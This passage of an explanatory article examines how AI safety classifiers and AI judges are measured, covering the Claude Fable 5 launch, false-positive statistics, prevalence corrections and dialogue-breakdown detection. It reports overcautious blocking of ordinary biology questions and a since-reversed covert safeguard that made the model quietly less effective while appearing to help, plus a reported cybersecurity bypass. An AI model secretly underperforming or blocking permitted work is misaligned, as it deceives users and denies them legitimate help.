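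The 0.38% was the difference between refusal rates with and without the original classifiers in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or 19 extra refusals. Anthropic noted at the time that the increase was not statistically significant. If the unguarded model already refused 3% of conversations, for example, two random samples of 5,000 would often differ by up to 0.7 percentage points through chance alone. The true effect could have been well above 0.38 points, or close to zero. The 0.05%, by contrast, is the share of live queries that the new classifiers flag. It is measured on much more traffic, and there is no baseline to subtract.

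The table above has the better comparison. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.073% on production traffic for their own implementation of the last generation and 0.050% for the final system, a drop of about 32%. This comparison is still imperfect because the two systems protected different models.

The measurement also doesn't fully support the phrase "on harmless queries." Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as a share of all queries in production traffic, so it includes any correct flags. If a fifth of the 500 flags per million queries were correct, the system would wrongly flag 400. The 0.05% is still useful as a low upper limit on the rate of wrongful flags among harmless queries.

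### The launch of Claude Fable 5

An average of this kind can hide a heavy burden on one group of users, as the launch of Claude Fable 5 showed. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor. Flagged requests fell back to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the app notified the user. Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions, but it had set the classifiers to be cautious and sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, a product head at the company, who expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline after launch.

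Complaints began within a day. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to Opus. ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. Such complaints are compatible with the promised 5%, though the article presents them as evidence that practice differed from it. If 4% of sessions involve biology and nearly all of those fall back, the overall rate can stay under 5% even though a biologist meets a fallback almost every time.

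When the classifier flagged the protein question, it was following Anthropic's launch rule, which was to divert most biology questions. The flag was still wrong by any ordinary view of what is dangerous, and Anthropic itself calls such cases false positives. Retraining the classifier on the launch rule would not have fixed them, so Anthropic had to change the rule.

The fourth safeguard, the invisible one, caused more anger. It targeted requests for help developing frontier AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original wording of the system card, Anthropic's report on its safety tests. The safeguard would make the model less effective at such work while it still appeared to help. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

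Goldman (2026) collected the reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Critics from the open-source and AI safety communities objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Anthropic reversed course within about a day of the launch, and a spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff". According to the 11 June changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), such requests now fall back to an Opus model, as requests in the other categories do.

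The hidden version was also nearly impossible to monitor from outside. It produced no refusals or fallbacks, so users didn't know there was a decision to appeal. A researcher who received a poor answer couldn't tell whether the safeguard had weakened it or the model had made an ordinary mistake. Only Anthropic could count how often the safeguard fired, and even it would have received no reports of wrongful flags. A visible fallback lets users report wrongful flags, though the spokesperson warned that users might experience more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

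On 12 June, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users because of a US government export order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report of a way to bypass the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The announcement gives no figure for this increase, so readers cannot compare it numerically with the improvement in blocking.

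### Why Anthropic accepted false positives

Anthropic's classifiers flag requests that are clearly harmful and also ambiguous ones, such as a request to find weaknesses in a piece of software, which could serve attack or defence. Anthropic also deliberately flags some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more harmful requests that look innocent. It also means that someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless material. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than at any earlier launch.

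Decision theory gives the argument a simple form. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. Blocking makes sense when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a wrongful block).

If letting a harmful request through does 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one (an invented figure), the operator should block any request with more than a 1 in 10,001 chance of being harmful. If a type of question is harmful one time in 5,000, this rule blocks all 5,000, and 4,999 of those blocks are wrong. It can therefore be reasonable to accept a very high share of wrongful blocks. The case is stronger when a weaker model answers blocked requests, because that inconveniences the user less than a refusal.

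According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the whole release for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. This let programmers and analysts use the model while biologists waited.

A company can easily underestimate the harm of wrongful blocks because its users bear most of it. In the same announcement, Anthropic says that biology and medicine offer AI's greatest opportunity to do good. If so, wrongful blocks are especially harmful in the field where missing a dangerous request is also most serious. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher whom Goldman quotes, complained about such blocks in work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Some of the harm also falls on the company. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*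 (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

### What outside evaluators measured

Independent testers ran the same classifiers on sets of tasks that differed from ordinary traffic. The Batch collected their results, and the percentages vary greatly depending on which tasks are counted in the total.

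| Who measured | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at launch | Sessions with a fallback | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis, a testing company | Tasks in a general index that fell back | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | Tasks refused or diverted | About 35% |
| Vals AI, a testing company | Biology and cybersecurity questions refused | Nearly 100% |

These figures are consistent with one another because benchmarks contain far more hard science than everyday chat does. Benchmarks therefore overstate how often a typical user encounters the safeguards, but they come much closer to the experience of a working scientist, for whom the session average is almost meaningless.

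The evaluators' main objection was that they could no longer tell what they were measuring. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that counted the answers from Opus and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Treating refusals as failures lowered the overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. This implies that the classifiers stopped Fable from answering at least 37.6% of these questions, because Opus answered that share correctly in its place. Testers who used Anthropic's coding tool had to search a separate log to learn which model had done a task, because the answer didn't identify it.

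The 30-day retention rule, which exists partly to help Anthropic find and reduce false positives, also made outside evaluation harder. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it would have had to expose its private questions.

### The update of August 2026

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. The company had rewritten the constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users could now expect answers about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic didn't consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology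 research.

Classifiers with different error rates can produce the same 85% drop in fallbacks. Suppose the old classifier produced 1,000 biology fallbacks, of which 100 were requests that should still be diverted under the policy, and the new one produces 150. If these include all 100, wrongful fallbacks have fallen from 900 to 50, or by 94%. If they include only 80, 70 wrongful fallbacks remain and the new classifier misses 20 requests that the old one caught. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers for harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no rate.

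The date of the change also depends on where a customer uses the model. Anthropic says it released the new classifier on its own apps and platform on 6 August, while customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait. During the gap, a hospital using the model through two suppliers could have seen very different fallback rates for the same questions. Someone unaware of the staggered release might have blamed the hospital's software.

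Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September with a further change to the cybersecurity safeguards. Axios reports roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, while Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60% fewer false positives. These are different measures, because an intervention can be correct. Anthropic also says that part of the improvement came from allowing users to search for software vulnerabilities, which it had previously blocked. A request that counted as a correct block in August could therefore count as an avoided false positive in September, even if the classifier's judgement had not improved. Axios also mentions 85% fewer interventions for medical and biology questions, but this is probably the August improvement rather than a further reduction.

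Some categories still seem to have more errors than others. To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges users for some requests it blocks before the model writes anything. It does so only for biology, distillation and frontier AI development, where it says its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. Cybersecurity is not on that list, which implies a higher rate there, but Anthropic's help page gives no figures. Users can report wrongful blocks through a feedback button.

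### Looking for what the guardrail missed

Almost all the figures in the Fable case concern requests that the classifiers flagged. To find misses, an operator has to examine conversations that the guardrail let through, for example by running a second, different check on them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Its output records whether a request may have been harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. Because the check runs after the reply, it doesn't delay or block it. It also takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to add only a few words.

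On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of those it rated high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. This is direct evidence that those methods had false negatives, but it doesn't show how many.

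A 1% false-positive rate still leaves many false positives to review. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 2,000 of a million conversations. Self-assessment would find 1,560 of them and also flag about 9,980 others, so only about one flag in seven would match the stronger classifier's verdict. That is tolerable for selecting conversations to review, especially if they are ranked by priority. But if a guardrail blocked users based on the same verdicts, most of its blocks would be wrong.

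The 78% measures only agreement between two automated checks, as does the comparison of Clio's ratings with Anthropic's classifiers. A conversation that misled the model when it answered may mislead it again when it assesses itself. Some of the 9,980 apparent false positives may be harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed.

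## Estimating true failure rates from imperfect labels

Suppose an assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations in a month, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) violate the operator's policy. A detector, such as a safety classifier or an AI judge, checks every conversation. It catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate conversations.

| | Violation | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
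| **Flagged** | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| **Not flagged** | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are real, so the detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 8%. The flag rate is 1.089%, almost eleven times the prevalence, which is the true share of conversations that contain the failure. Even a good detector can produce this result, because legitimate conversations outnumber violations 999 to 1, and a small error rate among them produces more false flags than there are violations.

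Precision measured on a benchmark doesn't carry over to live traffic. In Uber's test set, 892 of 2,076 messages should be blocked, and the guardrail that Pal and colleagues tested had a precision of about 96%, excluding the mixed messages. If only 0.1% of messages should be blocked, the same error rates would give a precision under 3%.

Pinterest has measured the prevalence of policy-breaking content on its platform every day for over a year, using a language model to label content. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain why they worry more about false positives than about missed violations. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. In the example above, catching 80% of violations instead of 90% would remove 100 flags, while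 raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1% would add 999.

### Correcting the flag rate

An operator that knows its detector's error rates can work backwards from the flag rate to the prevalence. The calculation uses sensitivity, the share of violations that the detector flags (90% here), and specificity, the share of legitimate conversations that it leaves alone (99%). Flags come from both groups, so

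flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence gives

flag rate = (1 − specificity) + prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Solving for the prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

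In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

The correction recovers the true prevalence because the error rates are exactly right. Suppose the false-positive rate is 1.05%, but the operator believes it is 1%. The detector produces about 11,390 flags, and the formula gives a prevalence of 0.156%, more than 50% above the true value. If the real rate is instead 0.9%, the formula gives −0.012%, which is impossible. The numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either can exceed the difference itself.

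To estimate the false-positive rate to within 0.05 percentage points with 95% confidence, the operator would need people to label about 152,000 legitimate conversations. Even then, the corrected prevalence would be accurate only to within about 0.056 points. If they instead labelled 152,000 random conversations without using the detector, they would find about 152 violations and could estimate the prevalence to within about 0.016 points.

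Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the general condition under which a corrected judge beats human labels alone. The judge's advantage is greatest when about half the cases are positive. If only 0.1% of cases are positive, their condition requires a detector with 90% sensitivity to have a false-positive rate below about 0.07%. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough there to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

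Dobi and colleagues usually report Pinterest's uncorrected figure and keep checking the labeller's error rates. They apply the correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about 10% of the measured prevalence, or when the labeller's bias approaches the size of the changes they want to detect. In the example, the false-positive rate is over 90% of the flag rate, so the operator needs the correction but can't rely on it much.

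Some operators only need to know whether violations stay below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the limit into a flag rate instead of converting the flag rate into a prevalence. With the example's error rates, a limit of 0.2% corresponds to a flag rate of 1% + 0.89 × 0.2%, or 1.178%. The observed flag rate of 1.089% is only 0.089 points lower, so the operator would still need to know the false-positive rate very precisely.

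### Sampling conversations that no detector flagged

Many operators have reviewers read only flagged conversations, which can measure precision but can't reveal violations the detector missed. For example, detectors at two services might each raise 10,890 flags, of which 900 are real, while one misses 100 violations and the other misses 9,100. Reviewers who read every flag would get the same results at both services.

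The reviewers also have to read conversations the detector did not flag, but a random sample would waste most of their time, since only one conversation in 1,000 contains a violation. Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, samples each at its own rate, and weights each group's results by its size.

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random conversations from the 10,890 that were flagged and find 83 violations. At that rate, all the flagged conversations contain about 904 violations. The reviewers also read 10,000 random unflagged conversations and find one violation. Each unflagged conversation they read represents about 99, so the estimate is 99 missed violations. The estimated total is 1,003 violations in about 1 million conversations, or 0.1%. Combining the two samples without weighting them would give 84 violations in 11,000 reviews, which would suggest a prevalence of 0.76%.

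The estimate of missed violations is based on a single conversation. Finding one violation in 10,000 conversations is consistent with about 3 to 550 misses in the whole month, so the detector's sensitivity could be anywhere from 62% to nearly 100%.

An operator can get a better estimate by using the detector's scores to decide which conversations to read. If 50,000 unflagged conversations scored just below the threshold and contain 80 of the 100 misses, reading a random 5,000 of them would find about eight misses, each representing only ten conversations.

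Dobi and colleagues take this further by selecting each item with a probability proportional to its number of views times a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. They then weight each sampled item by one divided by that probability. They use the score only to choose which items to label, never as a label itself, so if it becomes less accurate, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased. In production, this method raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

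Every item needs some chance of selection, or violations scored as harmless will never enter the sample, so Pinterest adds a small constant to each risk score. Selection also can't be weighted too heavily towards risky items. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power in a simulation, 20% of the sample were violations, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. The interval widened because a few items with a tiny chance of selection had very large weights, so each one sampled shifted the estimate a lot.

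### What zero failures in n reviews can show

Only 20 violations are left among the remaining 939,110 unflagged conversations in the example, so reviewers would probably find none in a sample of 5,000, even though some exist. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same difficulty in safety tests, where 2,000 trials of a model typically produce no failure, which doesn't show that its failure rate is zero.

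A sample without failures still puts an upper limit on the true failure rate. If that rate is r, the chance that n random conversations contain no failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit is the highest rate at which this chance is at least 5%, so it solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. For small rates, r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Two thousand clean reviews therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.15%. They can't rule out the example's 0.1% rate, which would produce a clean sample of that size about 14% of the time. Ruling it out takes about 3,000 clean reviews. For the 939,110 conversations, 5,000 clean reviews give an upper limit of 0.06%, which still allows for over 560 violations.

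The rule of three assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. If they miss a fifth, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. The rule also applies only to the kind of cases in the sample. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 AI judges in an educational product that were revised because they raised too many alarms. On a benchmark of 2,482 cases, the number flagged fell from 2,086 to 72. All 21 judges still caught every severe failure in a pool of 570 synthetic ones. If the developers tested each judge on the whole pool, it could still miss about 0.5% of such failures. If they split the pool among the judges, at about 27 cases each, the limit would be nearer 10%. Neither figure covers milder failures, which a less sensitive judge is most likely to miss.

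### Calibrating an AI judge on human labels

An AI judge can cheaply label a million conversations, which is more than a person can read. To calibrate the judge, the operator has people label a sample of the conversations, runs the judge on the same sample, and compares the two sets of labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

Operators can't infer a judge model's error rates from its general reputation. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 model configurations as judges of conversations with AI companions and found false-positive rates from 3% to 90%. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 26% of harmless conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 9%. Even a 3% rate would produce about 30,000 false flags in the example's million conversations.

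A judge's measured agreement depends strongly on which cases are sampled. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) evaluated a judge in live use with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.42 on 200 random cases but 0.04 on 234 cases selected because the judge had flagged them. Part of that gap comes from the selection itself, which leaves out most of the cases that the judge correctly passed. After the team rewrote the judge's prompt, its main fault changed from flagging too much to flagging too little. An operator therefore has to measure both error rates again after editing the prompt, or when a supplier updates the model behind the judge.

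Reviewers should also label before they see the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) displayed the verdict on its labelling form, and acknowledges that this pulls reviewers towards agreement and makes the judge look better than it is. For the same reason, it helps to mix flagged and unflagged conversations in one queue without marking which are which.

The same study shows that corrected rates can be unreliable when there are too few labels. Its estimate of specificity for one film catalogue rested on three negative examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. A judge can also give a nearly correct overall rate and still be a bad basis for deciding individual cases. The study's judge made 24 errors, but its 8 false positives partly offset its 16 false negatives, so the overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points.

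#### Carrying the judge's error into the confidence interval

A corrected rate has at least two sources of random error. The operator has judged only a sample of all possible conversations and has estimated the judge's error rates from a limited number of human labels. An interval that accounts for only the first source is too narrow. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with a fairly weak judge (90% sensitivity and 70% specificity), 95% intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value. Their corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

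Their formula for the variance of the corrected prevalence is

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − P)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + P² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

F is the flag rate among n judged conversations, P is the corrected prevalence, and Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. People have labelled m₀ legitimate conversations and m₁ violations. If the operator in the example has 1,000 labelled legitimate conversations and 200 labelled violations, the estimate is 0.1% plus or minus about 0.7 percentage points, so the prevalence could be anything from zero to 0.8%. About 99.9% of the variance comes from the specificity term and almost none from the million judged conversations, so labelling more violations would barely help. Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion at Pinterest, where they base the number of labels they collect on how many negatives they need.

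A bootstrap gives a similar interval by repeated simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of items from scientific peer reviews were similar. The model had been right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study resampled the papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for both accuracy figures and applying the Rogan-Gladen formula. It resampled whole papers because pairs from the same paper aren't independent. An operator that labels single replies should resample whole conversations for the same reason.

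A few labels among those 94 dissimilar pairs can also change the corrected rate substantially. If the model flagged 5% of pairs as similar, its three false positives among the 94 would give a corrected rate of 2.2%. One false positive would give 4.6%, and five would give a negative rate, which the study would set to zero.

#### Comparing two models with one judge

The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J with every corrected result. A high J doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. In the example, J is 0.89, but the interval is still far too wide because violations are so rare.

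Fiedler mainly warns against calibrating a judge on one model's answers and reusing the error rates for another's. He had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions from two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the corrected estimate using shared error rates was that Gemma was 33 points less accurate, with a confidence interval for the difference entirely below zero. The uncorrected comparison was also wrong, but by less.

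An operator that replaces its chat model should therefore label some of the new model's conversations before reporting that violations have fallen, because the judge may just be missing more of the new model's failures. Fiedler also asks researchers to state whether a result is corrected, how they calibrated the judge and which sources of error the interval includes. He advises them to make weaker claims when J is low and not to choose a correction because it gives the most favourable figure.

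### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also combines the two kinds of label, but it measures the difference between the judge's rate and the human rate directly, without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a judge flags 12% of 100,000 conversations as containing a wrongful refusal. People label a random 1,000 of the 100,000 and flag 9%, while the judge flags 11.5% of the same 1,000. The judge's rate is 2.5 points too high in this sample, so the operator subtracts 2.5 points from 12% and reports 9.5%.

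A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on all conversations − judge's rate on the labelled ones).

The estimate is again 9.5% with λ = 1 and equals the human rate of 9% with λ = 0. The operator picks the λ that gives the smallest variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples even plain PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be under their assumptions.

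PPI's main assumption is that the human-labelled conversations are a random sample of the live traffic. Lee and colleagues defend the Rogan-Gladen correction because it doesn't need this assumption. If an operator has a fixed set of labelled conversations in which half are violations, PPI will give a biased estimate for live traffic. The Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled set and on live traffic. That is also a strong assumption, since people who assemble a labelled set tend to pick clear cases. For monitoring, the safer choice is to label a fresh random sample regularly and use PPI++.

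No method can improve an estimate much with scores from a weak judge. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares AI judges with workers' own ratings of AI output. The best judge explained at most 8.5% of the variation between individual ratings, so using its scores could reduce the error of the estimate by at most about 4%. In practice, there was no consistent gain over human labels alone. The detector in the running example catches 90% of violations, but most of its flags are false, and PPI++ would reduce the error by less than 4%. For rare violations, an operator gains much more by using the detector's scores to choose which conversations people read.

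When failures are more common, PPI can greatly reduce the number of true labels needed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) used a judge that was right about 82% of the time to help establish an upper limit on a failure rate before release. At one setting, PPI reduced the number of true labels by about 70%, but the test needed 8,943 sessions instead of the 3,045 needed with perfect labels. A live service records its sessions anyway, so this tradeoff would usually be worthwhile.

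*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where human labels are very scarce. Its method estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. This restriction introduces some bias but reduces random variation. The basic version had up to 9% lower mean squared error than comparable methods. A version that first grouped conversations by the judge's confidence had up to 30% lower error than the best alternative, with the largest gains where labels were fewest.

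### When reviewers disagree

All these corrections treat human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that reviewers agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements.

Some disagreement comes from mistakes. Pinterest compared trained reviewers' labels with labels decided by its policy experts. A majority vote of three reviewers had a false-positive rate 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's in one policy area and 1.3 points lower in another. A single reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of the acceptable items in the first area. Expert-labelled sets probably contain many difficult cases, so the rate on ordinary content should be lower. But when only 0.1% of conversations contain a violation, a reviewer who wrongly flags even 0.1% of the rest will report almost double the true prevalence. Reading every reported violation a second time removes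 many of these errors and adds little work, because so few are reported.

Human reviewers' mistakes also distort the judge's calibration. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the judge's measured sensitivity then describes its agreement with the reviewer, not with the truth. An operator that knows the reviewers' error rates can correct for them, provided that the judge and reviewers make their mistakes independently. This independence is doubtful when the same misleading sentence in a conversation could fool both.

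High percent agreement can also be misleading. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) used GPT-5-Nano to apply a written safety policy to two public datasets. The model agreed with the human labels on about 92% of scored items in the first dataset and 93% in the second, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.838 in the first and 0.766 in the second. Chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common. For example, if 0.1% of items are violations, two reviewers who approve everything without reading it agree 100% of the time.

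Other disagreements remain after everyone has read the conversation carefully. Suppose the policy forbids "medical advice", and the airline's assistant repeats the dose printed on the packet to the traveller who asked how much paracetamol to give her daughter. A pharmacist may consider that harmless information, while the airline's lawyer may call it medical advice. The policy doesn't settle the question, so this conversation may have no single true label.

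Suppose three such reviewers label 1,000 conversations. All three find a violation in 10 of them, exactly two in another 15, and only one in another 20. The violation rate is 1% if the airline requires all three to agree, 2.5% if it requires a majority, and 4.5% if one vote is enough. Labelling 100,000 conversations would make each figure more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together. Replacing the lawyer with a second pharmacist might lower the majority figure even if the assistant's answers stayed the same. Any published prevalence, including OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, depends on who wrote the criteria and who applied them.

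An operator can separate mistakes from real disagreements by showing the reviewers their conflicting labels and asking for reasons. A reviewer who overlooked a sentence will usually change the label. If the pharmacist and the lawyer both keep theirs, someone with authority over the policy has to decide whether doses from the packet count. Until then, the airline can report the rate under each reading.

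Pinterest's experts do something similar with widely viewed items that the labeller keeps flagging. They sort these items into cases of unclear policy, new threats and false detections, and revise the policy text or the labeller's instructions accordingly. Dobi and colleagues also keep numbered versions of each policy and periodically relabel older data under the current one. Without relabelling, an airline that decides in March to count packet doses as medical advice would report a rise in violations even if its assistant was giving the same answers as in February.

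## Measuring coherence turn by turn

If a reviewer marks a conversation only as "incoherent", engineers don't know what to fix. It helps to divide the faults into kinds that different reviewers can recognise:

- Contradiction: the reply conflicts with an earlier reply.
- Forgetting: the reply ignores a fact or instruction that the user has given.
- Irrelevance: the reply doesn't address the latest message.
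- Repetition: the assistant repeats itself for no good reason.
- Loss of the goal: the reply fits the latest message but no longer helps with what the user set out to do.

Suppose a woman asks a general chatbot to help her plan a dinner.

| Turn | Her message | The assistant's reply | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She is cooking for six on Saturday, and her brother can't eat nuts. | Asks how many courses she wants | Coherent |
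| 2 | She wants two. | Suggests mushroom risotto, then baklava, which contains nuts | Forgetting |
| 3 | She points out the nuts. | Apologises, suggests lemon tart instead and adds that she can cook the risotto on Friday | Coherent |
| 4 | She asks for a plan for Friday. | Advises her to make only the tart, because risotto doesn't keep | Contradiction |
| 5 | Her cat has just eaten some butter, and she asks if that is dangerous. | Explains that a little butter rarely does a cat serious harm | Coherent |
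| 6 | She asks how much rice she needs. | Explains where risotto comes from | Irrelevance |
| 7 | She asks about the rice again. | Gives the same history of risotto | Irrelevance and repetition |
| 8 | Her oven has broken, so she can't bake the tart. | Compares the prices of new ovens | Loss of the goal |

A program that checks whether a conversation stays on one subject would wrongly flag turn 5, where the user changed the subject and the assistant followed. Turn 8 is more debatable, since she might really want a new oven before Saturday.

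A reviewer who saw only the latest message and reply would probably miss the faults in turns 2, 4 and 8, and the repetition in turn 7.

### The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge

Much of the research on detecting these faults uses data from the Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge, a series of competitions for which people labelled conversations with chatbots. Its main task does not ask what kind of fault a reply contains. It asks whether the reply causes a dialogue breakdown, which means that the user can no longer easily continue the conversation. Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné (2025), in *ChatChecker*, list the three labels:

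- not a breakdown: the conversation is easy to continue;
- possible breakdown: it is difficult to continue smoothly;
- breakdown: it is difficult to continue at all.

People disagree about such judgements, so the challenge collects many for each reply. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (Ghassel, Li and Zhu, 2025) reports that 15 to 30 annotators labelled each reply in the fifth edition, from 2020. The official label is the one with the most votes.

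Later researchers often merge "possible breakdown" with "breakdown", which can change a reply's label. Suppose 30 people label a reply, and 12 choose "not a breakdown", 10 "possible breakdown" and 8 "breakdown". The official label is "not a breakdown", with 40% of the votes. After the merger, 18 of the 30 votes count as "breakdown", so that becomes the label. A single label doesn't show how divided the annotators were in either case, so an operator that collects its own labels should keep the individual votes.

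The merger also makes breakdowns very common, at about 65% of the 1,950 English replies in the test set, judging by the scores that Mayr and colleagues report. These replies come from chatbots from 2020 or earlier, and a current commercial assistant presumably causes far fewer breakdowns.

### How a language model detects a breakdown

A detector of this type receives the conversation so far, the latest reply and instructions that define a breakdown. It returns a label, a short reason and a confidence between 0 and 1. In one example from Ghassel and colleagues, a chatbot says that it's nice to go shopping alone and, two replies later, that it's fun to go shopping with somebody. A good detector would label the later reply a breakdown and give the contradiction as the reason.

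Ghassel and colleagues got better results when they asked the model for its reason before its label. When they asked for the label first, the reasons that followed were often overconfident. A language model writes one word after another, so its label can depend on reasoning that comes before it, but reasoning written afterward tends to justify the label already given.

The reason helps a reviewer find the relevant turns quickly, but it is generated text and may be wrong even when the label is right.

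### Detect, Explain, Escalate

Checking every reply with a large model takes a lot of compute, so Ghassel and colleagues trained a small one, Llama-3.1 8B, to do it. They had a larger model, Llama-3.3 70B, write an explanation for each label in a set of labelled replies from the challenge, then trained the small model to produce both the label and the explanation.

The table shows how often three detectors agreed with the reference labels. The two untrained models received instructions but no examples.

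| Detector | English replies | Japanese replies | Service phone calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, untrained | 73.2% | 65.0% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, trained | 81.5% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, untrained | 82.7% | 81.3% | 75.1% |

Training brought the small model close to a much larger one in English but helped little in Japanese. The highest scores in the study, 85.5% for English and 89.0% for Japanese, come from longer prompts tested on only a tenth of the data. For English that is about 200 replies, so the margin of error is around five percentage points.

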